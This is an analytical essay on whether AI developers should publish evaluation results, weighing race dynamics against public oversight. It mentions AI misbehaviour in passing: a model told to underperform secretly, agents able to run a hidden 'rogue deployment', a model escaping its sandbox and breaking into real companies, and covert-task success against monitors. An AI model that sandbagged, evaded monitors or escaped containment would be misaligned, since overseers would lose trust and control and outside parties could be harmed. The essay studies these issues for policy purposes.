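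In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, less often when they were ahead, and more often after their opponent had chosen it. These results come from exploratory analyses, and the participants had much less to lose than a company does. Still, they suggest that learning of a rival's lead could make a follower more reckless, even when the models predict that the follower will give up.

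AI companies seem to react quickly to news of progress. OpenAI has said it launched an effort to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites this as a documented response to a competitor's progress. The episode shows that a rumour can redirect research, though working on a mathematics problem is a much smaller commitment than building a new model.

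### Do these models describe published evaluations?

The race models treat capability as a single number that everyone can measure exactly. Published evaluations give many numbers, which may imply different gaps between developers, as those for Anthropic's Model 2 did. A competitor would see a wide gap if it relied on the model's score for diagnosing research problems, but a close race if it relied on the index of overall capability. In the example above, widening the gap from 0.3 to 1.1 lowers the risk with public information from 70% to zero.

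Neither race model includes a case in which one side publishes and the other doesn't. Rivals can also test each other's released AI systems, so publishing evaluations of those systems changes what rivals know much less than the move from private to public information does in the race models. Publishing results for internal systems, which rivals can't test, changes it more.

#### Repeated disclosure

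In both race models, developers learn about capabilities once, choose how cautious to be, and see who wins. Real developers publish every few months and can respond to what they read, which gives them a way to slow down together that a single round does not allow. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace if their competitors slowed down too.

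*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. Both firms can avoid this danger by developing no faster than safety research advances. Each might agree to this limit as long as it expects that breaking it would lead the other to start racing.

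Secrecy makes cheating more attractive because a firm can build a lead before its competitor notices. Suppose that safety research advances half as fast as a firm could develop its models, and that new models stay hidden for six months. A firm that secretly works at full speed while its competitor keeps to the pace of safety research will gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the game-theoretic model, restraint cannot be sustained at any level of openness when the risk of disaster is low, because firms do better by racing. When the risk is high enough, restraint is possible even if new models stay hidden for a long time. At intermediate risk, it is possible only if the delay before disclosure is short. Racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, so prompt disclosure allows restraint but does not guarantee it.

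In this model, knowing a rival's internal capability can make the race safer even when the firms are level, which is when Armstrong and colleagues find such knowledge most dangerous. The results differ because firms in this model race repeatedly and can punish each other for speeding up, whereas firms in Armstrong and colleagues' single-round race can only try to win.

Openness can also backfire in a repeated race. *Racing to Ruin* concerns firms that can permanently stop development but learn that a competitor has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is too long, both may race forever. With a shorter delay, each may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. When the firms trust each other only moderately, shortening the delay can therefore first prevent an early stop and then, once the delay is short enough, make one possible again.

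#### Truthful disclosure

The race models also assume that public information is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. But American officials learned of their mistake in 1961, and the United States still went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so fear of being behind cannot explain most of that growth.

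AI companies are more likely to omit evaluation results than to invent them. In Ding's model, a laboratory with evidence of a dangerous capability decides whether to publish a warning, and a rival decides whether to accelerate. In Ding's example, the rival loses 6 by accelerating once the danger is confirmed, but accelerating also gains it 10 if the laboratory is advanced, and nothing otherwise. The rival therefore benefits on average from accelerating if the probability that the laboratory is advanced is above 60%.

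Among laboratories with such evidence, 70% are advanced. If all of them had to publish, the rival would always accelerate. Voluntary publication weakens the signal but doesn't remove it, because advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival accelerates and so publish less often. In one version of the example, 18% of them publish, compared with 28% of the others. The probability that a laboratory that publishes a warning is advanced then falls to exactly 60%, and the rival accelerates about 61% of the time.

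Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the laboratory's lead were too large to overcome, news of its progress would discourage the rival from accelerating.

#### A winner who takes everything

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI will transform the world, so coming second is worth little when enmity is high. So far, coming second in AI has been worth a lot, because followers have found customers for their own models. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the competition between the United States and China is a race. The competition in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also has no finish line, and firms earn profits throughout that depend on how far ahead or behind they are.

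A smaller prize makes the race safer. With two developers and μ = 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average risk from 33% to 19% with private information, and from 42% to 23% with public information. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that an advantage from moving first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a competitor's experience.

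### Which facts decide

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. The model uses four variables: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about the technology itself. The same variables largely determine whether publishing capability results is dangerous.

The leading developers are only months apart. In a single decisive race, public knowledge of their capabilities does the most harm when the gap is this small.

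It is less clear how much a developer could gain by skipping precautions. If they take weeks, as OpenAI's pause in training did, skipping them will rarely change who is ahead when the nearest competitor is months behind, though it might when two companies are within days of each other.

Decisiveness is hard to measure, and nobody appears to have estimated it for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields and to rise as researchers become surer of what works. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible, and the United States greatly increased its spending.

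The evidence is mixed on whether an AI company can count on keeping its lead. Models improve predictably as they get larger, which suggests that a company with more computing power can count on staying ahead. But OpenAI's long stall in pretraining suggests that a lead can depend on solving a problem at the right time. If AI systems take over most AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, and the race would become more decisive.

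Knowing each other's progress can help developers hold back together if they believe that a disaster is likely and would ruin them all. If they think the risk is small, they will race regardless of what their competitors publish.

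## Arguments for and against publishing the results

In 2023, ARC Evals, a testing group that later became METR, had to decide how much to publish about its work on GPT-4 and Claude. It asked Paul Christiano, who ran its parent organisation, to explain why he wanted it to publish more. His essay, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), covers test results, descriptions of what a system does well and badly, and small design improvements that testers can't easily separate from the results. Christiano thought sharing all of this would reduce the risk from powerful AI, even if it also attracted investment.

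### Christiano's argument

A developer that underestimates its own model will probably take too few precautions. The security a laboratory needs, for example, depends on how much harm a stolen model could do. A developer may also trust a safeguard that its model can already defeat, perhaps by wrongly assuming the model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano expected that governments would also respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, unless a serious accident forced them to act first.

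Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing capability information were five to ten times the harm from faster progress. If the true benefit were half as large as he thought and the true harm three times as large, the ratio would fall to between 0.83 and 1.67, and at the low end sharing would do more harm than good.

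Christiano accepted that published results can attract investors and give researchers ideas. He expected the effect to be small because AI developers were already running short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm would achieve little. They also knew their own models best, so a published result would mostly inform people outside the field. Useful techniques also tend to be discovered anyway. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently found the trick of having a model write out its reasoning.

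The essay is about existing systems, most of which competitors could try themselves. Its argument that insiders already know the results is weaker for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which no rival's engineers had used when Anthropic reported on it.

### Faster agents now, slower progress later

Christiano also doubted that speeding up the development of language-model agents would do much harm. In these systems, a language model works towards a goal in many small steps, often using tools. He reasoned that if companies spent billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, a later rush of investment in agents could make AI much more powerful very quickly. Making some of those improvements early, he argued, would leave fewer to be made in such a rush.

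He guessed that each day of progress gained now through better agents would give back half a day later, and thought any figure from zero to 0.9 was reasonable. A later day is worth more than a present one, because researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be paying more attention. Let r be the share of a day given back and v the value of a later day compared with a present one. Speeding up agents by a day is then a net gain if

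r × v > 1

If r is 0.5, a later day has to be worth more than two present days, and if r is 0.2, more than five. Christiano estimated v at about two for technical research, or often much more, and expected it to be even higher for policy. He was therefore unsure whether better agents were good on net, but leaned towards thinking they were.

Christiano assumed that developers were investing very little in agents when he chose his value for r. He noted that r averages zero across all kinds of progress and is lower in areas that already receive heavy investment. Agents have since become central to what the leading developers build and sell, so r is probably well below 0.5 today.

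Christiano also liked agents because they work in steps that people can read. Overseers can check each step, and a given level of ability requires a less powerful underlying model. Critics replied that developers would probably improve agents by training them end to end on complicated tasks, which would make their behaviour harder to check. As Christiano expected, models still write out their reasoning. But developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning, as the critics predicted, and the written reasoning has become a less reliable guide, as OpenAI found when it told Astra to underperform secretly.

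Christiano's argument for publishing test results requires only that the benefits of better understanding outweigh the harm from faster AI development, so a reader can accept it while rejecting everything he wrote about agents.

### Publishing capabilities and publishing methods

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, has distinguished openness about what AI systems can do from openness about how developers build them. When developers share code and algorithms, the leader loses its head start and so the option of pausing. For example, a developer that needs six months to make a finished system controllable can pause to do the work if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only three months, pausing would let a possibly less careful competitor go ahead. Bostrom thought losing the option to pause mattered more than any general increase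 in the speed of AI development.

Society can do most of its planning if it knows what AI systems can do and what developers intend to build next, even without access to the code. Bostrom pointed out that this knowledge would also help a government see when it needed to take control of a project. But he thought openness about capabilities could do harm, because in some race models it makes developers less careful even if nobody learns how to build anything.

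An evaluation report can include both a score, which describes a capability, and a full record of how an agent earned it, which could help someone build a better agent. ARC Evals removed complete transcripts from its 2023 report, along with its more detailed accounts of how agents performed with its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it work in steps. Its best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk and done little to advance dangerous capabilities, and it thought most stakeholders would have approved. But some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, so ARC Evals chose to be cautious "for the time being".

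In one worrying case, a published account of a dangerous-capability evaluation had already led someone to build an agent. Toran Bruce Richards told ARC Evals that the description of its tests in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card had inspired him to create Auto-GPT, a popular program that had a language model pursue a goal by planning and carrying out one step after another. ARC Evals thought a similar project would soon have appeared anyway, since LangChain, another tool for building agents, predated the published description. Christiano remarked that both tools became popular before they worked well. The episode is good evidence that a system card can spread an idea, but it does little to show that the card brought a dangerous capability closer.

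ARC Evals also planned to share some of the unpublished material with AI laboratories and policymakers. The leading developers could therefore have learned more than the public, while start-ups, hobbyists and most outside critics had only the shorter published version.

### What publication could cost

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) proposes that once a company's models reach a certain score, the company should publish its best internal results, let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under monitoring, and explain publicly why it believes they are safe. Its author once believed that announcing milestones would make competitors race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. The author also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing, much as the Soviet Union learned about the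 Manhattan Project while Congress did not.

One commenter doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If they don't, domestic competitors would learn a lot from the disclosures. The commenter expected these to point rivals towards the right research, help them raise very large investments, and let them distil the models. Published scores could do the first two, but distillation depends on access to the model.

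Another participant replied that the industry and its investors basically know what is happening already. Outsiders don't, and without a credible source they can dismiss talk of powerful AI as hype. The participant also asked whether American companies would spend more on safety if their competitors were further behind. If they wouldn't, a closer race does less harm than the critics fear.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), were more worried about who would use the information. Even if nine out of ten groups are careful, the tenth may be the most willing to build and release a dangerous system, so indiscriminate sharing helps the least careful group most. They also observed that a developer can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one, which is a reason to wait when the consequences are unclear. However,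 a warning loses value with time. A hospital, for example, gains little from hearing about a new hacking ability after attackers have it. Christiano argued that silence was not the safe default, because limiting public understanding could itself be catastrophic.

The developer also bears a commercial cost. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a "narrow window" in which a laboratory can earn back its spending before competitors catch up and profits shrink. If competitors normally need six months to catch up and a publication saves them one, the developer loses a sixth of that window. Customers may benefit from the earlier competition, and the public suffers only if dangerous systems arrive sooner or developers become less careful. A company estimating the harm from publication is likely to mix its own losses with the public's. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe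 and Unethical* predicts that project leaders will exaggerate the harm from openness. It argues that the true harm is smaller because the main foreign adversaries will very likely know what is happening anyway.

Compulsory publication might also discourage testing, because a company that can't keep an embarrassing result private may decide not to run the test. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and policy plans for advanced AI, raises this problem in its *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026).

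### What the public gains

Published results can persuade people who doubt that AI is dangerous. In 2023, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy offered money for new tests of AI agents. It wanted tests that would help experts with very different views agree on whether extreme capabilities were plausible soon, according to *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*. But high scores may also convince sceptical investors that such capabilities are plausible.

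Officials need information that doesn't depend on the companies they regulate. The AI Futures Project warns that if results stay secret, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge will be the companies' own employees, who have a strong conflict of interest. Publication lets academics, judges and legislators check what those employees tell the government.

Outside critics can also find mistakes. Bostrom suspected that developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get less objective feedback on safety, which would make outside criticism of safety work especially useful. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a METR employee describes how METR prepared a report on risks inside four AI companies. METR had to justify each piece of information it wanted to publish by linking it to a specific risk, and for months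 only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Once the companies had finished their redactions and METR could talk to more people, those people raised many new considerations.

A safety framework is more meaningful when outsiders can tell whether a model has reached one of its thresholds. METR could disagree with Anthropic about the threshold for automated research because Anthropic had shown it the evidence. The METR employee thinks researchers at competing companies would be the best watchdogs, since they have the most relevant expertise and a strong reason to expose a competitor. The readers who could gain most commercially from a report may therefore also be best able to find its errors.

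Secrecy can also concentrate power. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* includes a guess that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. If that capability is the ability to do the company's research, a few executives and officials could make enormous decisions before anyone else knows those decisions need to be made. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* suggests that a company with AI this capable may find secrecy both feasible and attractive.

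The general case for openness is much older. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* discusses a 1989 essay in which Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy harms a country more than it helps in the long run, even when the country is competing with an adversary. Kantrowitz used "openness" to mean public access to the information people need for public decisions. That would include the fact that a model can attack a hospital, but not necessarily how to train the model.

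### How large the speed-up is

Nobody has measured how much time evaluation results save a competitor. The best estimate is that GPT-3's publication brought similar work at DeepMind and Google forward by six months, but OpenAI had published far more than evaluation results. The speed at which other developers caught up with Mythos Preview is consistent with its evaluation results having had a large effect or none.

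The AI Futures Project has made rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under different rules. If companies published nearly all their research, it expects about 67% to leak. If they published only redacted reports but their researchers could come and go, it still expects 47%, mostly because people remember what they have worked on. It estimates that confining researchers to the site and cutting off their communications would reduce this to 14%. The project admits its staff are not security experts. But if the figures are even roughly right, published test scores are a smaller source of leaks than engineers who are free to talk.

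Some changes since 2023 give publication greater drawbacks than Christiano assumed. Developers now report on models that competitors can't use, and the tests have become more commercially interesting. In a 2023 survey, the AI researcher Jonathan Uesato was even more confident about the benefits of dangerous-capability evaluations than about those of general capability tests, partly because they were less closely tied to general progress. That distinction is harder to defend for a test like Anthropic's CoBench, which measures how well a model solves the company's own research problems. A competitor would want to know that score even if it had no interest in safety.

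### Whether anyone acts on a warning

If nobody acts on the results, publishing them does more harm than good even if it speeds up rival developers only slightly. Suppose that acting on a published warning would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 4 percentage points, while the speed-up raises it by 0.5 points. Publishing is then worthwhile if the chance that somebody acts is above 12.5%. If the speed-up raises the risk by 2 points instead, the chance has to be above 50%.

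Nate Soares, a longtime AI safety researcher, doubted in the same survey that there was "any workable plan" for responding once dangerous capabilities arrived. Soares agreed that society probably needs to see what models can do, but worried that tests would miss the real problems and create a false sense of security. Soares wanted people to work on hard limits to AI capabilities instead of more measurement.

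Most of the survey's other respondents were more hopeful. Ajeya Cotra, who was running Open Philanthropy's grant programme for new tests, reported the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023). Of 47 senior people working on catastrophic AI risk, 30 replied. Eleven thought the grants would do more good than harm, 14 leaned that way, four (including Soares) had no idea, and one leaned against. Oliver Habryka, who leaned in favour, said the effect depended on the projects, and would have opposed a $5 million training run for a new agent.

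This is weaker support for publication than it seems. Cotra told respondents in the invitation that the grants would probably bring superhuman AI sooner but that the benefits outweighed this, which may have influenced some answers. Cotra also disclosed being married to Christiano, one of the respondents. And the question was about paying for new tests, whereas a company that publishes results from an unreleased model gives its competitors more specific information.

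Developers now have more of a plan than they did when Soares answered. Their safety frameworks connect test results to safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release after finding that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI could have done this without telling anyone, so publication mainly helped outsiders see that it had kept its promise. Anthropic's record, however, supports Soares. The company has replaced its original promise to pause with a more conditional one, and says that announcing a threshold mostly failed to persuade others to act.

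Governments have shown they will intervene. The newsletter *This Week in AI #3* (engincanveske, 2026) described the US government in late June 2026 as standing between the most advanced models and their users. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only 20 companies, and Anthropic's best model was returning after 19 days offline. Officials may have relied more on private briefings than on anything the companies published. They had also paid little attention that month to GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose published score rivalled that of Mythos, so a high score alone does not seem to be enough to prompt intervention.

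METR's work inside AI companies shows a clearer link between publication and political pressure. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan for regular public assessments of the whole industry. The first was its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they operate without any human knowing. Because the findings were public, an advocacy group was able to use them in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* (2026) to urge Congress to require independent assessments of this kind.

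## Which safety statements also state a capability level

Publishing safety results would be much less controversial if a developer could tell the public how safe its model is without telling rivals how capable it is. Some safety statements are themselves claims about capability, while others concern the model's behaviour or the company's conduct and imply less about what the model can do. The table has one example of each main kind, all from documents Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026.

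| Kind of statement | Example | What it implies about capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do something | Anthropic: "We have determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | An upper limit |
| The model can do it, but safeguards prevent it | OpenAI: Astra "meets our Critical threshold", and "we significantly strengthened our protections" | A lower limit |
| Tendency | Anthropic: "Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" | Little, unless the behaviour takes skill |
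| Incident | Anthropic: a partner "observed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a sandbox vulnerability" | The model can do at least what it did |
| Company procedure | Anthropic: "we commit to regularly evaluate our models against catastrophic risk thresholds" | Nothing directly |

### Upper and lower limits

A rival learns from Anthropic's statement about CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, that Mythos 5.1 is below that level. That alone leaves a wide range of possible capability levels, but Anthropic also had to justify the statement. It wrote that the model rarely produced novel ideas, tended to settle on the same design however people prompted it, and drew up plans that ignored limits on laboratory space and staff. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and those who had also tested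 Mythos 5 rated the new model equal or lower.

A rival that reads this explanation learns roughly how far below CB-2 the model is and that biologists saw no improvement since June. Better evidence for an upper limit on a model's capability also tends to show its actual level more precisely.

A safety statement can reveal an upper limit on a model's capability even when some of the evidence for it is withheld. METR, whose findings appear in the same card, concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Its confidence rested partly on a source it could not disclose, so readers have to take more on trust.

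OpenAI's statement about Astra sets a lower limit on the model's capability, because Astra must be able to do at least what the Critical level requires. The stronger protections affect what users can get from the model but don't change its capability. A developer can also publish both an upper and a lower limit for one model, as Anthropic did in June when it placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but warned that without safeguards the model could help well-resourced attackers.

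In August, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The warning set neither an upper nor a lower limit on Astra's capability, but it still gave rivals a reason to raise their estimates.

### A four-state example

Developers often publish a conclusion about a model's risk rather than its capability. Because risk also depends on safeguards, this conclusion can partly hide how capable the model is.

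In a simple example, capability is either high or low, and safeguards are either strong or weak. A rival thinks all four combinations are equally likely. Risk is high only when a highly capable model has weak safeguards.

| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | Low risk | High risk |
| **Low capability** | Low risk | Low risk |

If the developer truthfully announces that risk is high, only one combination is possible, and the rival knows that capability is high. If the developer announces that risk is low, three combinations remain, and capability is high in one of them, so the probability the rival assigns to high capability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

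The announcement means something different to a rival that already knows how strong the safeguards are. If it knows they are weak, perhaps because its own staff have bypassed them, "risk is low" can be true only if capability is low. If it knows they are strong, risk is low whether capability is high or low, so its estimate stays at 1/2.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, sorted four real models in much the same way. They first asked each model questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. For illustration, they treated 60% correct answers as high capability and 20% compliance as weak safeguards.

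Only GPT-4o answered at least 70% of the questions correctly and complied at least 50% of the time. OpenAI's o1 answered about as many correctly but complied less than 15% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied less than 15% of the time, but answered only 55% and 45% of the questions correctly. A reader told only that o1, Claude and Gemini were low-risk would not know which of the three was highly capable.

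### When a risk statement reveals nothing

A truthful statement about risk is uninformative about capability only if risk does not vary with capability, given what the reader already knows. In terms of Bayes' rule, the developer must be as likely to make the statement about a highly capable model as about a weak one:

P(statement | high capability, reader's knowledge) = P(statement | low capability, reader's knowledge)

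In the four-state example, the developer always announces low risk when capability is low, but only half the time when capability is high. A rival that hears the announcement can therefore infer that low capability is more likely than it was before the announcement.

Rivals will usually be unsure whether the safeguards work. If q is a rival's probability that they are strong, then after hearing that risk is low, its probability of high capability is

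q / (1 + q)

This is 0.33 when q is 0.5, 0.47 when q is 0.9 and 0.5 when q is 1. A rival learns less from a statement that risk is low when it has more trust in the safeguards.

Strong safeguards are themselves evidence of capability, so a developer can't keep capability fully private by convincing everyone that its safeguards would hold whatever the model could do. The example assumes that strong safeguards are equally common on capable and weak models, but in practice developers add them because a model is capable. If a developer builds strong safeguards for 90% of its highly capable models and 30% of the others, a rival that learns of the safeguards raises its probability of high capability from 0.5 to 0.75. Hearing that risk is low then tells the rival nothing more. Anthropic restricted biology research more tightly on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 than on weaker models such as Opus 5, so a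 reader could tell which models worried the company more even without any scores.

A developer could also publish a single figure for risk and keep its components private. Mowshowitz explains that in the August risk report, Anthropic divides the risk from misaligned models into the probability that something goes wrong, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that isn't prevented. If one model could do 100 units of harm with safeguards that stop 99% of it, and another could do 10 units with safeguards that stop 90%, 1 unit remains in each case. If both models are equally likely to misbehave, they carry the same risk despite the tenfold difference in the harm they could do.

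But a sceptical reader will ask for the separate figures, and one of them, the expected harm, depends on capability. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but questions whether anyone can measure its parts. If nobody can, outsiders have little reason to believe the total. Less detailed reporting, such as publishing a broad risk category, also makes it easier to describe a model's safety without revealing its capability level, because models with different capabilities can share a category.

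### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues want companies to report both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results, which strengthens the case for safety but also reveals more about capability. In the four-state example, a post-mitigation test causes harm only if capability is high and safeguards are weak. When the test causes no harm, there is still a 1/3 chance that the model would be dangerous without its safeguards. A pre-mitigation result changes that chance to 0 or 1. The public then learns whether its safety depends on the safeguards, but this is the same fact as whether the model is highly capable, so no wording can disclose it to the public and hide it from a rival.

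When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. The safeguards stepped in consistently on every cyber test in Anthropic's September card, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 and did not report separate scores for the newer model. Rivals had been able to test Opus 4.8 since May, so they would have learned nothing about the new underlying model from this conclusion alone.

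Anthropic published scores for Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off. In one test, the model had 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. It succeeded 245 times, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. In another test, it had to find flaws in open-source software and exploit them. It took control of 17 of roughly 830 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5, but was no better than either at finding flaws. A rival could infer that Anthropic's recent progress had been in writing attacks.

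Anthropic had a safety reason to include these scores. It wrote that bypassing Fable's safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible, and the scores indicate what an attacker who succeeded would gain. Without the scores, a hospital would know only that Fable was no more dangerous than Opus 4.8 as long as the safeguards held.

As a minimum, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* would accept companies stating only whether a model exceeded a threshold set in advance, provided government institutes got access to the pre-mitigation model. Rivals would not see the exact score, but they would still learn which side of the threshold the model was on.

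Describing a result as a risk still reveals the model's capability if the reader knows that no safeguards are in place. Bowen and colleagues cite an early draft of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which asked companies to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. The figure for risk without safeguards would reveal capability in this way.

### Tendencies

A model's honesty under pressure reveals little about its capability, since weak and strong models can both lie. But some claims about good behaviour are convincing only if the model lacks certain abilities. For example, Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception by Mythos 5.1, which is much less reassuring if the model could have hidden it.

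Anthropic's case that its models are safe to use internally begins with the claim that they probably lack strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. To support it, Anthropic has to publish how good its models are at acting secretly, which also shows how that ability changes from one model to the next. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time when it did not reason in writing first and 13.9% when it did. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time in both conditions, against an older monitor.

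### Procedures

A promise to test models regularly reveals nothing about any particular model, because the developer would make the same promise whatever its models could do. Procedures are informative when the developer chooses them based on what a model can do.

Anthropic writes that it may skip expensive work, such as trials measuring how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, if a model does not push the frontier. A rival that sees no such trial in a model's card can infer that Anthropic did not expect the model to be exceptional. The tests a company has stopped using also show roughly what its models can already do. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them, and it dropped the CyberGym hacking test from the card because the test had become too easy.

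A company could prevent these inferences by running the same tests on every model and reporting only that it had done so. It would then have to pay for trials that were unlikely to change its conclusions and keep running tests that no longer measured anything. The public would also gain little, because knowing that a model was tested is not very reassuring without the result.

Descriptions of procedures can still tell governments much of what they want to know. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, lists areas in which AI companies disclose too little: how they acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of their models after release. Only testing is directly about what a model can do. A company could withhold its scores and still describe who has access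 to its model weights, how it investigates complaints and who can stop a release. Details of its training data would be more useful to a competitor, but as a clue to its methods rather than its models' capabilities.

### Incidents

A report of a safety incident also shows that the model is capable of what it did. Anthropic rated the severity as low when Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the isolated test environment meant to contain it, but competitors still learned that the model could get out of at least one sandbox.

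Break-ins at real companies reveal more about capability. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three such break-ins. These figures don't give a success rate, because the models may never have tried to attack a real company in most of the runs. The break-ins do show a minimum level of ability, but that minimum is not very high if the targets had weak defences.

On 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), in the US Congress, complained to Anthropic that the company had not released the logs. A later letter from the office asked which models were involved, what instructions they had received, what their written reasoning showed, how one model had tried to obtain money and how close it had come to succeeding. The answers could help Congress judge whether Anthropic had been negligent, but they could also help a rival judge how long a chain of actions the model could sustain. From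 the full logs, a rival might also learn how to get similar behaviour from another model.

An account limited to causes and consequences would reveal less. Anthropic could explain that a faulty test set-up had connected its models to the internet, name the affected companies and describe how it had fixed the set-up, without describing the method of attack. It would still have to disclose that the models got into the companies' systems, because the companies most need to know that, and this fact sets a lower limit on the models' capability.

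A company's own failures are easier to separate from capability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes safeguards missing from contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. The lapse shows poor oversight and could have happened just as easily with a weak model. But readers also learn that one safeguard was absent for those chats. If Anthropic then said that the risk from them had been low, readers could infer that the models were not very dangerous, that the contractors were unlikely to misuse them, or that other protections were enough. Only the first explanation concerns capability, so the inference is weaker than in the four-state example.

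Reports of misuse by customers generally reveal the least about capability levels. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance. Criminals mostly have to use the models Anthropic sells, which rivals can test themselves. Rivals may still learn of a use they had not thought to test.

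### What rivals already know

A statement cannot reveal a capability level that its readers have already measured. Anthropic often benefits from this, intentionally or not, when it compares a new model with an older one. In July, it described Opus 5 as "not more capable overall than our most capable general-access model", Fable 5. It had also written that Opus 4.8, in May, and Sonnet 5, in June, did not advance its capability frontier. The public learns from such statements that a new model is unlikely to bring new dangers. A rival that has tested Fable 5 also learns an upper limit on Opus 5's overall capability, which it could soon have found for itself.

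Such comparisons reveal more when they rest on private tests. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly above Opus 5 on Anthropic's overall capability index but slightly below it on CoBench, the test built from the company's own research problems. Anthropic thought the CoBench result might be an artefact, partly because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations. A rival with access to both models could have compared their general abilities, but not their CoBench scores.

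In August, Anthropic wrote that Model 2, an internal model, was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Rivals had no way to test Model 2, but they could combine that statement with what they knew about Mythos 5 to get a lower limit on Model 2's capability.

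## Redacting, delaying and omitting results

A developer that wants to publish a safety finding without giving rivals all the details behind it can cut passages, delay publication or leave out a result. AI companies have done all three, usually saying that the withheld material would help competitors or people who want to cause harm.

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models when it withheld details about GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave only a general outline of the training data and method, and omitted the model's size and hardware. The report did discuss the model's dangers at length and include exam scores, so competitors could still see how well GPT-4 did on a bar exam.

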